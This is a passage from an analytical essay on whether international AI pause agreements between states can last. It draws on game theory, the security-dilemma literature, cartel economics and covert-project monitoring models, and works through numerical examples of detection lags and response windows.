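These averages are far from the typical case. With an average lag of eight months, B finds half of all projects within five and a half months, when A's lead is still below 0.9. But about one project in 90 stays hidden for three years, by which time A has doubled its capability six times and leads by 63. The few projects that stay hidden for a long time account for most of the average. Discounting at 10% a year helps only slightly, raising the critical lag from 8.7 to 9.3 months.

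No real lead could grow without limit. A covert project has a fixed supply of chips unless it brings in more, which makes it easier to find, so m would rise as the project grew. Returns to research may also diminish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. Total computing power doubles every six months in that model, so research capacity doubles once a year. If A's capability also doubled once a year, the critical average lag would be about 17 months. Two other limits in the model are the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower and a finite end point for capability.

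The result also depends on how A values its lead. If A counts doublings, the expected lead is the average lag divided by the doubling time, or 1.3 doublings for a lag of eight months and 2 for a lag of a year. The lead then grows steadily with the lag, as in the earlier model, with no sudden jump at 8.7 months. The compounding case is therefore most worrying if each doubling is worth about twice as much as the last, as might happen if a state expected one more advance to decide the rivalry.

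Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cap the gain by treating the AI race as something that a state either wins or loses. They give the continued agreement a value of 1, and both defeat and a catastrophe that harms everyone a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning, x the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

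W(1 − x)p < 1.

They suggest W = 1.5 and x = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if it gave the cheater at least about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection might keep that chance close to 50%, while a long secret project could push it much higher. The threshold depends heavily on W. If W is 2, meaning that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%. If W is 1.5 and x is more than a third, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state sure to win.

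Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this last implication is unrealistic. A state with a large enough lead could give up some of it to develop AI more safely, which would reduce x. They also note that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a global catastrophe, so treating the two as equally bad may make cheating look less attractive than it is. Both points suggest the real threshold for p could be lower than 74%.

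### Cheating out of fear

A's lasting lead is also B's lasting disadvantage, so a state that would never cheat for gain might still cheat for fear of being left behind. The political scientist Robert Jervis's essay *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is about how the steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe. Jervis argued that fear of exploitation drives this dilemma more than anything else. In a stag hunt, hunters who will starve unless they eat today may chase a rabbit instead of helping to catch the stag, even if they prefer venison and trust their companions.

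In the stag-hunt version of the AI pause, the payoff is 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for cheating a restrained rival, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for lone restraint. Let μ be A's estimate of the chance that B will cheat whatever happens. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − μ) if it restrains itself and 2(1 − μ) + μ if it cheats, so restraint is at least as good as cheating when μ is no more than ½.

Now suppose that a cheated state falls behind for good, so that being the only one to hold back is worth −8 instead of 0. Nothing else changes, and A still doesn't want to cheat a partner it trusts. But A now holds back only if μ is at most 1 in 10.

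Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, prove the general version. Peace is possible only if each side's mistrust is below a cutoff, which falls as the harm from being attacked first increases. Even if everyone knows that side B is peaceful, B will attack if it mistrusts side A too much. A can foresee this, so it attacks as well.

Jervis observed that when being cheated does a state little harm, it can wait to see what the other state does before choosing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about small disturbances on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to intervene early in other countries' affairs, which threatened those countries.

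The value of waiting depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose B sees A's choice before making its own, and cheats whenever A appears to have cheated. A then gets only 1 by cheating, and with the original payoffs it can restrain itself as long as μ is no more than 2 in 3. If being cheated is worth −8, the cutoff is 18%, which is still higher than the 10% when neither could see the other's choice. But if B also mistakes restraint for cheating one time in ten, the cutoff drops to 9%. At these stakes, monitoring with that many false alarms would make it slightly harder for A to restrain itself than no monitoring would. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find more generally that moving in turn makes peace easier only if such mistakes are rare enough.

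In Jervis's view, the best situation is one in which a state suffers little if its partner cheats on an arms agreement but suffers a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. A permanent AI lead would undermine both conditions. B would suffer badly from being cheated, and A would lose little if the agreement collapsed, since its income afterwards would be close to what it was before.

States can disagree, with each other and internally, about which situation they are in. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how much harm falling behind would do, and someone who accepted the supporters' estimate would have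 found it hard to recommend waiting.

Fear can also stop officials from considering restraint at all. In 1903 a British army memorandum assessed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both countries built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

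## What happens when cartel members can build lasting capacity?

A cartel member that cheats by cutting prices keeps no advantage once the others respond, but one that builds a new factory still has the factory after the cartel ends. Economists have modelled cartels with lasting capacity since the 1980s, and this work is probably the closest economics has to a theory of a state that trains AI in secret and keeps the result.

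### Spare capacity as temptation and threat

A cartel member has spare capacity if it could produce more than its quota. Spare capacity makes cheating more profitable, because the cheater can supply more of the customers it lures away. It also makes punishment harsher, because a firm with idle machines can do more damage in a price war.

Take two firms, East and West, that sell the same product. Customers want 100 units a year and will pay up to 10 for each. Production costs nothing, and each firm can make up to 60 units. In the cartel, each firm charges 10, sells 50 units and earns 500 a year. If East secretly charges slightly less, it sells all 60 of its units and earns almost 600.

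When West finds out, it starts a permanent price war. West can't drive East's profit to zero, because it can supply only 60 of the 100 units that customers want. East can always charge 10 for the other 40 and earn 400, which is also its average profit in equilibrium.

The cartel's compliance condition depends on the ratio of the yearly gain from cheating to the later fall in the cheater's profit. Here the ratio is (600 − 500)/(600 − 400), or ½, so at a discount rate of 10% the cartel can tolerate a lag of up to 6.9 years before West responds. If both firms can make 100 units, cheating brings in 1,000 a year instead of 600, but a price war leaves both firms with nothing. The ratio is then 500/1,000, which is still ½. Spare capacity makes cheating more profitable but the price war more damaging, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly as long as the firms are the same size.

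They don't cancel in every market. *Dynamic Duopoly* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) models two firms that choose both prices and capacities over many rounds, each seeing what the other did before. If capacity is hard to change, the firms generally keep some of it idle. The idle capacity makes the threat of a price war credible, but the firms have to pay for it, so they can't earn as much as a monopolist would. If capacity is easy to change, they may be able to earn as much as a monopolist.

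*Excess Capacity and Collusion* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1990) presents a simpler version in which firms agree on prices but not on investment. Each firm independently chooses its capacity once. Then, knowing each other's capacities, the firms repeatedly set prices at the highest level that the threat of a permanent price war can support. In a 1986 draft, Davidson and Deneckere found idle capacity in every equilibrium except those that looked like ordinary competition, and less collusion always went with less idle capacity. Idle factories in such an industry therefore do not show that a firm is about to cheat.

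The same reasoning suggests that cartels are less stable during booms if capacity is tight. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints* explains that firms already producing all they can have little spare capacity to punish a cheater, and that a recession restores the threat of punishment by leaving machines idle.

Idle capacity may not help cartels in practice. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* objects that these models cover only whether members will obey the rules, not whether firms want to join. It argues that when firms can stay out, large cartels can't survive if excess capacity is high. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Normann and Fonseca found that more capacity led to lower prices in laboratory markets with two or three sellers. That fits the idea that the temptation to cheat outweighs the threat of punishment, but more capacity would also lower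 prices among firms that had never colluded.

### When one firm expands in secret

Suppose East and West start with 60 units each, and East secretly builds another 40. East can now supply the whole market, so it earns 1,000 a year by cheating. West can supply only 60 units, so East still earns 400 in a price war. The ratio rises to 500/600, and the longest tolerable lag falls from 6.9 years to 1.8.

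How well the cartel survives East's expansion depends on how much capacity West already has:

| West's capacity | East's yearly profit in a price war | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | None |
| 60 | 400 | 1.8 years |
| 75 | 250 | 4.1 years |
| 90 | 100 | 5.9 years |
| 100 | 0 | 6.9 years |

If West has only enough capacity to fill its quota, it can't punish East, because East earns as much in the price war as it did in the cartel.

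West could build more capacity after it discovers the cheating, but it might not want to. With 60 units against East's 100, West earns 240 a year in the price war. If West expanded to 100, both firms would earn nothing. East therefore has little reason to fear a later expansion, unless West expects that expanding would force East back into an equal cartel.

If West notices East's construction site before East starts to undercut, it can expand to 100 units while the cartel is still working. This restores the longer tolerable lag and lets West keep earning 500 a year, less the cost of the plant. If West first learns of the expansion from lost sales, it is too late to do this.

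### Plant that nobody can unbuild

East's extra 40 units are useful only until the price war starts, since East then earns 400 with or without them. In other markets, a large plant continues to add to its owner's profit after the rival responds.

Feuerstein and Gersbach (2003), in *Is capital a collusion device?*, analyse two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If either firm breaks their agreement, the punishment is that cooperation ends for good. When capital is irreversible, a cheater has to pay for its new plant forever, which makes cheating less attractive. But the cheater can also build a very large plant before the punishment starts, and this makes the punishment milder. Feuerstein and Gersbach find that the second effect is stronger, and that collusion breaks down at realistic interest rates.

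In a simplified example, the price is 150 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit of capacity costs 30 a year, with no other costs. If both cartel members produce 30 units, each earns 1,800 a year.

If firms can rent capacity by the year, a cheater earns the most by producing 45 units, which brings in 2,025 a year until the other firm responds. Both then produce 40 units and earn 1,600 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the cartel can tolerate a delay of up to 6.4 years before the other firm responds.

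If capacity is permanent and the cheater builds 52 units, it earns 1,976 while its rival still produces 30. When the rival responds, the cheater's plant is already supplying the market, so the rival's most profitable choice is to produce only 34. The cheater then earns 1,768, just 32 less than in the cartel. The tolerable lag is 1.7 years.

A bigger plant makes cheating harder to deter. At 59 units, the cheater earns 1,829 before the response and 1,799.5 after it, so the cartel can tolerate a lag of only about two months. As the plant approaches 60 units, the punishment shrinks much faster than the gain from cheating, so for any lag, however short, some plant size makes cheating worthwhile. The rival could hurt the cheater more by flooding the market, but it would also hurt itself.

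Investment can also undermine a cartel by changing who expects to stay in business. *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2000) models an industry in which firms differ, invest, and enter or leave, and all have the same information. Collusion is hard to sustain when one firm is likely to leave soon, presumably because it has little future profit to lose. A firm that expands enough to threaten its rival's survival may therefore give the rival a reason to cheat too.

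In Fershtman and Pakes's simulations, only the colluding industry had price wars, but it also offered more and better products, and customers ended up better off despite the higher prices. The model doesn't cover secret expansion, since its firms hide nothing from each other. Feuerstein and Gersbach's model comes closer, because the cheater can build its plant before its rival reacts.

### Norwegian cement

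Extra capacity can also win a firm a larger share of the cartel's profits. Suppose East has 100 units and West has 60. In a price war they earn 400 and 240 a year. If they restore the cartel and divide the market in proportion to capacity, East earns 625 and West 375. Both prefer this to the price war, and East earns 125 a year more than it did before it cheated.

Norway's cement producers divided their market this way openly. From 1923 they sold through a joint office, which set each firm's domestic quota according to its share of total capacity. The cartel didn't limit capacity, and the firms exported whatever they couldn't sell at home. After the Second World War they needed government permission to expand, but that requirement had ended by the mid-1950s.

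Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, report that Norwegian cement production rose by 150% between 1955 and 1968, while domestic consumption rose by only 50%. By 1968 the firms were exporting 828,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as their total production in 1955, at prices below what the cement cost to make.

The firms had not simply misjudged demand. In 1957 one of the two big producers forecast that consumption in 1967 would be 1.35 million tonnes, and it was 1.358 million. In *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, Steen and Sørgard also conclude that the quota rule best explains the overbuilding.

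Röller and Steen estimate that in 1968 a single monopolist would have earned 48 million kroner more than the cartel, and competing firms 107 million less. The race for quotas therefore cost the firms about 31% of what they could have gained from perfect collusion that year, compared with 22% for 1955–68 as a whole. The firms did better than theory might suggest. Brander and Harris, in *Anticipated Collusion and Excess Capacity*, find that if a rule of this kind leads firms to build excess capacity, they end up worse off than if they had never cooperated. The Norwegian firms, however, could sell their surplus abroad. They merged in 1968, and the merged company closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

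The cement makers built their kilns openly, so this is evidence about what agreements leave out, not secrecy. German cement makers had raced to build under a similar rule in the 1920s and 1930s, and several Japanese industries did the same after the Second World War. An AI limit that capped training runs but let each side accumulate unlimited chips might have the same result, especially if the parties expected their chip stocks to count in the next round of negotiations.

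### The vitamin cartels

The cement firms could see each other's plants, but members of the vitamin cartels studied in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) had to check on each other. The paper estimates how much delay in these checks the cartels could withstand. In the early 1990s, the Swiss company Roche and 20 other firms fixed the markets for 16 vitamin products. Managers met every three months to compare their reported sales with government trade statistics. Each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so a country's exports revealed a good deal about a particular firm.

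The members had enough spare capacity to cheat. For vitamin C, Igami and Sugaya find that cutting the detection lag from three months to one would have made the cartel only slightly more stable, but a 12-month lag would have made it unsustainable. Twelve months is far shorter than the 6.9 years that East and West could tolerate, even though their calculation gives the cheater no lasting gain.

Part of the reason is that the calculation assumes much less patient firms. A unit of profit next year is worth only 0.8 today, a discount rate of about 22%. Igami and Sugaya chose 0.8 partly because a lower number would have made the vitamin C cartel unstable almost from the beginning, while a higher one could have made it look stable throughout. The 12-month result is therefore weak support for a general rule, but it does suggest that a real cartel can tolerate much less delay than the cartels in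 textbook examples.

The lasting capacity that damaged this cartel belonged to Chinese producers outside it. They had a cheaper way to make vitamin C, and more than 20 firms had entered the market by 1995. That year the cartel was still setting quotas as if Chinese supply would stop growing. Demand weakened at about the same time, and the cartel collapsed in August. In Igami and Sugaya's simulations, neither the growth in Chinese supply nor the weaker demand would have destroyed it alone. The cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene, which had little outside competition, lasted until the US authorities prosecuted them in 1999.

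The incentives of the vitamin C cartel's members could change even if they caught no one cheating. As Chinese sales grew and the cartel's market shrank, Roche, which had the lowest costs, could expect to win more by competing than its fixed quota allowed. Two states that agreed on an AI limit could face a similar problem if a third country stayed outside the agreement and kept building.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

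Suppose state A has secretly trained a model beyond the limit it agreed with state B. It has accumulated chips, models and know-how. The chips resemble industrial plant in many ways, but the models and know-how mostly don't.

B may be able to find A's chips, much as West might notice East's construction site. But because a trained model is a file, B could inspect every data centre in A and might still not learn how capable A's best model was. B then wouldn't know how large a response to prepare. In the economic models of Benoit and Krishna and of Davidson and Deneckere, firms can hold the right amount of capacity in reserve because they know how much their rivals have.

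A firm also has to sell its extra output to profit from it, and those sales leave traces, which the vitamin makers looked for in the trade statistics. By contrast, A could benefit from a secret model without selling anything, by using it inside its own laboratories to write code or plan experiments. The gains from cheating could then build up for a long time without producing the evidence that usually exposes a cartel member.

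Both kinds of stock can outlast the agreement. CCLE (2026), a South African research centre, summarises recent work by Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff with the phrase "capacity has memory", meaning that investment decisions made during a cartel can permanently change an industry's path. Unlike a kiln, which is expensive to maintain, a stored model costs almost nothing to keep and loses its value mainly when B builds something as good.

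Chips become outdated, and their owners can put them to other uses. Both facts may make a race to acquire them more likely. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, finds that firms are more prone to race each other to build when they can recover more of their investment and when capacity wears out faster. Capital that doesn't last may leave a cheater with a smaller permanent advantage but still encourage both sides to build too much.

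The comparison is weaker for growth. A cement kiln can earn money for another kiln, but it doesn't make the next one easier to design. East also has no use for more than 100 units of capacity, because customers want no more than that. An AI model, however, might speed up research on its successor, and there is no obvious point at which extra capability would stop being useful to A. If secret progress compounds in this way, even the permanent plant in Feuerstein and Gersbach's model understates the lasting advantage from cheating.

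It fails most clearly if A can use what it has built to stop B from responding. A model good at breaking into computer networks might help A sabotage B's data centres or discover B's plans. B's reserve of chips would then be less useful just when B needed it. The capacity models have no equivalent, because a firm in them can outproduce its rival or drive it out of business but can't attack its factory. East's expansion, for example, cuts West's profit in a price war from 400 to 240 but doesn't disable West's machines.

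B does have options that West lacks. It can impose sanctions or try to cut off A's chip supply, which might hurt A even if B's models never caught up. But B can't use idle chips as quickly as West can use idle machines. West can flood the market the day it discovers the cheating, whereas B first has to train a model while A continues to advance. And if B keeps a large stock of chips ready to respond to cheating, A may reasonably wonder whether B is preparing to cheat.

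## How long would a rival have to answer a secret AI advance?

If a state has to train new models before it can answer a rival's cheating, the time it has depends on how quickly the cheater can change the balance between them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this time for a pause between two countries, where the leader is about six months ahead in AI capability and the follower has less compute. In the main case the follower cheats, so its covert project first has to catch up with the paused leader. The leader keeps its lead if it restarts before the follower catches up.

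### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up what the leader already knows through publication, imitation or theft. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's research adds the same amount of progress each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion therefore slows as the follower catches up.

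Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)exp(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens after

ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

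Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

Catching up takes longer than the raw lead, which is the number of months by which the follower trails. For a follower that has been keeping pace, the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months, the time it would need to cross the gap at its current speed. But much of that speed comes from diffusion, which weakens as the gap narrows. The catch-up time is therefore (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the raw lead, a multiple that is always greater than 1 and rises with u.

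Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower trails by six months. The follower has been advancing about 16.7 units a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After the leader stops, the follower covers 69 units in the first six months but needs another six for the remaining 31. By the end it is advancing only 3.4 units a month, all from its own research.

These figures fit the estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. It puts the raw US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes much of China's progress to training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

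Gan uses these estimates to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, an eight-month lead implies a share of 58%, and a four-month lead implies 94%. With a six-month lead, the full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 81%. Nobody has measured this share directly, so it is only as reliable as the two judgements behind it.

Because so much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, secrecy can give the leader a fair amount of extra time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

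### The window shrinks during the pause

The full model covers the stretch from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The leader would need 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. The two countries agree to stop for 36 months early in this stretch, but they keep buying chips.

Research capacity in the model doubles every year, so a covert project that starts two years into the pause has four times the capacity of one that starts on the first day. The gap it has to close is no wider, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year of compliance and 5.7 after two. It would fall further if diffusion also sped up with compute, but in the model it does not.

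Inspections that were fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. Suppose inspectors reliably discover a covert project within ten months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, the inspectors find out two months before it draws level. If it starts in month 12, it has already been ahead for more than a month when they find out.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses similar reasoning, with much larger numbers. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. It would hold back AI software from about 2030 while compute kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's estimates imply that ten times as much compute makes a runaway cycle of AI-driven research about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, a cycle that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a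 day in 2040.

These times depend heavily on how much research speeds up with compute. If quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, as Gan assumes, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also objected that some steps take a fixed time. More chips will not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The one-day figure is therefore probably too low, but a response that takes months would be too late under any of these estimates.

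Plan A's compute would double about every five months until 2033, close to the six months in Gan's model, and then every one to three years. The response window would therefore shrink more slowly during a pause in the later period. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve gradually. Hardware growth would then no longer shrink the window, but new software is more likely than new hardware to leak to covert projects.

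### Would both countries agree to the pause?

Gan combines the response window with a game between the two countries. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first, and the payoffs leave out the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each payoff is calculated from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out, which means it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 =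 2.5 to each country.

The countries first agree on a level of monitoring and pay for it. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, evidence of the cheating turns up at random, an average of m times a month. If evidence turns up early enough, the other country can restart, and both end up in an open race worth 1.0 to each. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6.

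Detection is early enough only if the response delay ends before the follower catches up. The main example sets this delay to zero, so detection can come at any time before the follower catches up.

The leader's threat to restart has to be credible. Once the leader discovers the cheating, restarting would cost money and raise the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. With these payoffs the leader would still restart, because it would recover half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and lose 0.8 to development spending and the added danger. If the follower believed that the leader was too afraid of a race to respond, no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from cheating.

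Compared with restraint, cheating gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if the rival finds out in time. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. With a response window of w months, that chance is 1 − exp(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

In the logarithm, 2.2 and 1.5 are how much better a successful breakout and mutual restraint, respectively, are than an open race. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, because the evidence has half as long to turn up. At the start of the pause, when w is 12, the countries need only 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months for a finding, which is far longer than the window.

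Each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from cooperation. Monitoring that yields m findings a month costs each country 27m, and restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will fund more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
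|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window in month 18.9. Until then, cooperation is supportable, meaning that both countries can monitor enough to deter cheating and still do better than they would by racing. In month 24 they could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could expect from racing. Even in the early months, the model does not predict that the pause will hold, because racing is still each country's best reply if it expects the other to race.

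### Deterring a breakout that would probably succeed

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement is stable only because a country that weighs the odds beforehand would decide not to cheat, since the 32% chance of losing 1.5 slightly outweighs the 68% chance of gaining 0.7.

This protects a country only from a rival that makes roughly the same calculation. A government that cared more about controlling AI, or was too confident that it could keep its work secret, might cheat anyway and would more likely than not get away with it.

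Preventing breakouts is much more expensive than deterring them. To keep a breakout's chance of success to 10%, the countries would need ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month at the start of the pause. This is six times the minimum and would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The most monitoring they would pay for, 0.056 findings a month, still leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause.

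### What moves the date

The date on which the pause stops being supportable is sensitive to most of the model's inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Response delay of one month | 14.8 |
| Response delay of two months | 10.9 |
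| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally effective safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress at the start | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | Never supportable |
| Countries start level and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |

Each month of response delay shortens the pause by about four months, because it uses up a month of a window that is already shrinking. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to its scheduled end. After month 31.8, the leader will restart before a new covert project can catch up.

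Rivals have less time to respond when the gap between them is small. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it catches up. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be about 3.4 months and a pause could start, but it could be supported for only about five months.

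Between countries with equal capability, a cheater moves ahead as soon as it starts, so catch-up time is no longer a useful measure. Whether a pause is supportable then depends on how large a lead would settle the rivalry. If a lead of six months at full speed is enough, a pause between equals is never supportable. The pause is supportable until month 5.7 if the lead must be nine months, and until month 22.8 if the cheater has to complete the whole 18-month stretch.

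Plan A would narrow the AI gap between the United States and China. According to Forethought, the American share of world compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, and both countries would have access to the same published algorithms. China may find such a deal more attractive than one that kept it at the same disadvantage. In Gan's model, though, a more even balance gives each side less time to respond.

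Unequal stakes also make cooperation harder to sustain, but for a different reason. If the leader would win 60% of control in an open race, cooperation can be sustained only until month 2.9, because the follower gets less from both racing and restraint while a successful breakout is worth as much to it as before.

The countries can extend the pause by making it safer. The model assumes that safety research continues throughout, but that the follower's is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe with a full 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game. This raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and the burden of monitoring easier to bear, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Because this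 calculation applies a simulated change to an assumed risk, the finding that the pause could be longer is more reliable than the estimate of 6.6 extra months.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs are Gan's own illustrative choices, and modest changes to them greatly affect the results. For example, nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe a country faces if it breaks out alone. If that risk is 15% instead of 20%, a successful breakout is worth 3.45, the critical window rises to 8.8 months, and the pause stops being supportable around month 11, almost eight months earlier.

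The game's risks also differ from those in the model's own simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader facing that risk would not restart after discovering a breakout, so at first nothing deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth much less and the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

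In the simulations, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe much more if the first country to complete the stretch can also end the danger from the other's AI. If both sides keep a two-year pause, the risk falls from 80% to 7% when that country can do this, and from 99% to 79% when it can't.

The game covers a single review, at which each country makes one final decision. In month 12, the payoff for restraint is 2.5 before monitoring costs, which assumes that the pause will last, yet on the same figures cooperation fails less than seven months later. Governments that expected this would value restraint less and might cheat sooner. But the game also leaves out later rounds in which countries could reward each other's restraint, and Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make agreement easier. Monitors never raise false alarms in the game, which is another reason to treat the dates as optimistic.

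The follower's breakout may also be less decisive than the payoffs imply. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months. The follower catches up in month 12, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated compute, completes its remaining research in 3.6 months, and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

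The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before either country finishes. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader has little to fear from this follower, and the more serious danger is that the leader will cheat. The main example assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4.

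The model also assumes that the follower hides its entire normal research programme. A real covert project would probably be smaller. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that one would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. A smaller project would take longer to catch up but might be harder to find.

The speed of AI progress outside the pause has little effect on the date. If the full-speed stretch takes 36 months instead of 18, with the same six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time at the start, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The shrinking of the window is more certain than any particular date, because it happens whenever compute keeps growing during a pause and more compute speeds up research.

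### The first defector's chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie leave out the response window and instead ask how likely the first state to cheat is to win the race that follows. With the values they suggest, cheating is not worthwhile if p, the cheater's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, is below about 74%.

To compare the two models, suppose a cheater is certain to win the race if it stays hidden until the window closes, and has an even chance if its rival finds out in time. If q is the chance of timely discovery, the cheater's chance of winning is p = 1 − q/2, and keeping p below 74% requires q to be at least 52%. The equivalent figure in Gan's game is 32%. With a 12-month window, the average wait for discovery could be no more than about 16 months, compared with 31 months in Gan's game.

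The models give different results because they assume different losses for a cheater that is caught. In Gan's game, a caught cheater ends up in an expensive race with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and loses about twice as much as it would have gained by succeeding. With Aarne and Petrie's values, the loss and the gain are almost equal. Monitoring needs to be better when states are less afraid of a race.

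They also disagree about which side is harder to keep in an agreement. Aarne and Petrie think it is the stronger state, because it may expect to win anyway and would be giving up more. They suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions in return. Gan thinks it is the weaker state, because the agreement preserves each country's existing share of control, so the country with the smaller share has less to lose. The leader may therefore reject an agreement that treats unequal states as equals, while the follower is tempted to cheat on one that locks in the leader's advantage.

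The simpler model helps compare kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider AI chips with a built-in security processor. These processors could let a state prove that it had kept the rules while leaving it physically able to break them, or they could block forbidden computations outright. With blocking, if one state finds a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips are still locked, and the cheater can extend its lead while the rival works to unlock them. If the processors only report what the chips are doing, the rival can resume development as soon as it sees a breach, which may keep the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%.

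Blocking forbidden work becomes safer than detecting it if a very short burst of that work could settle the rivalry before anyone responded, because even immediate detection might not help. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours. That judgement would become harder to defend if compute kept growing through a long pause, as under Plan A.

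## How fast could a covert AI project build a lead?

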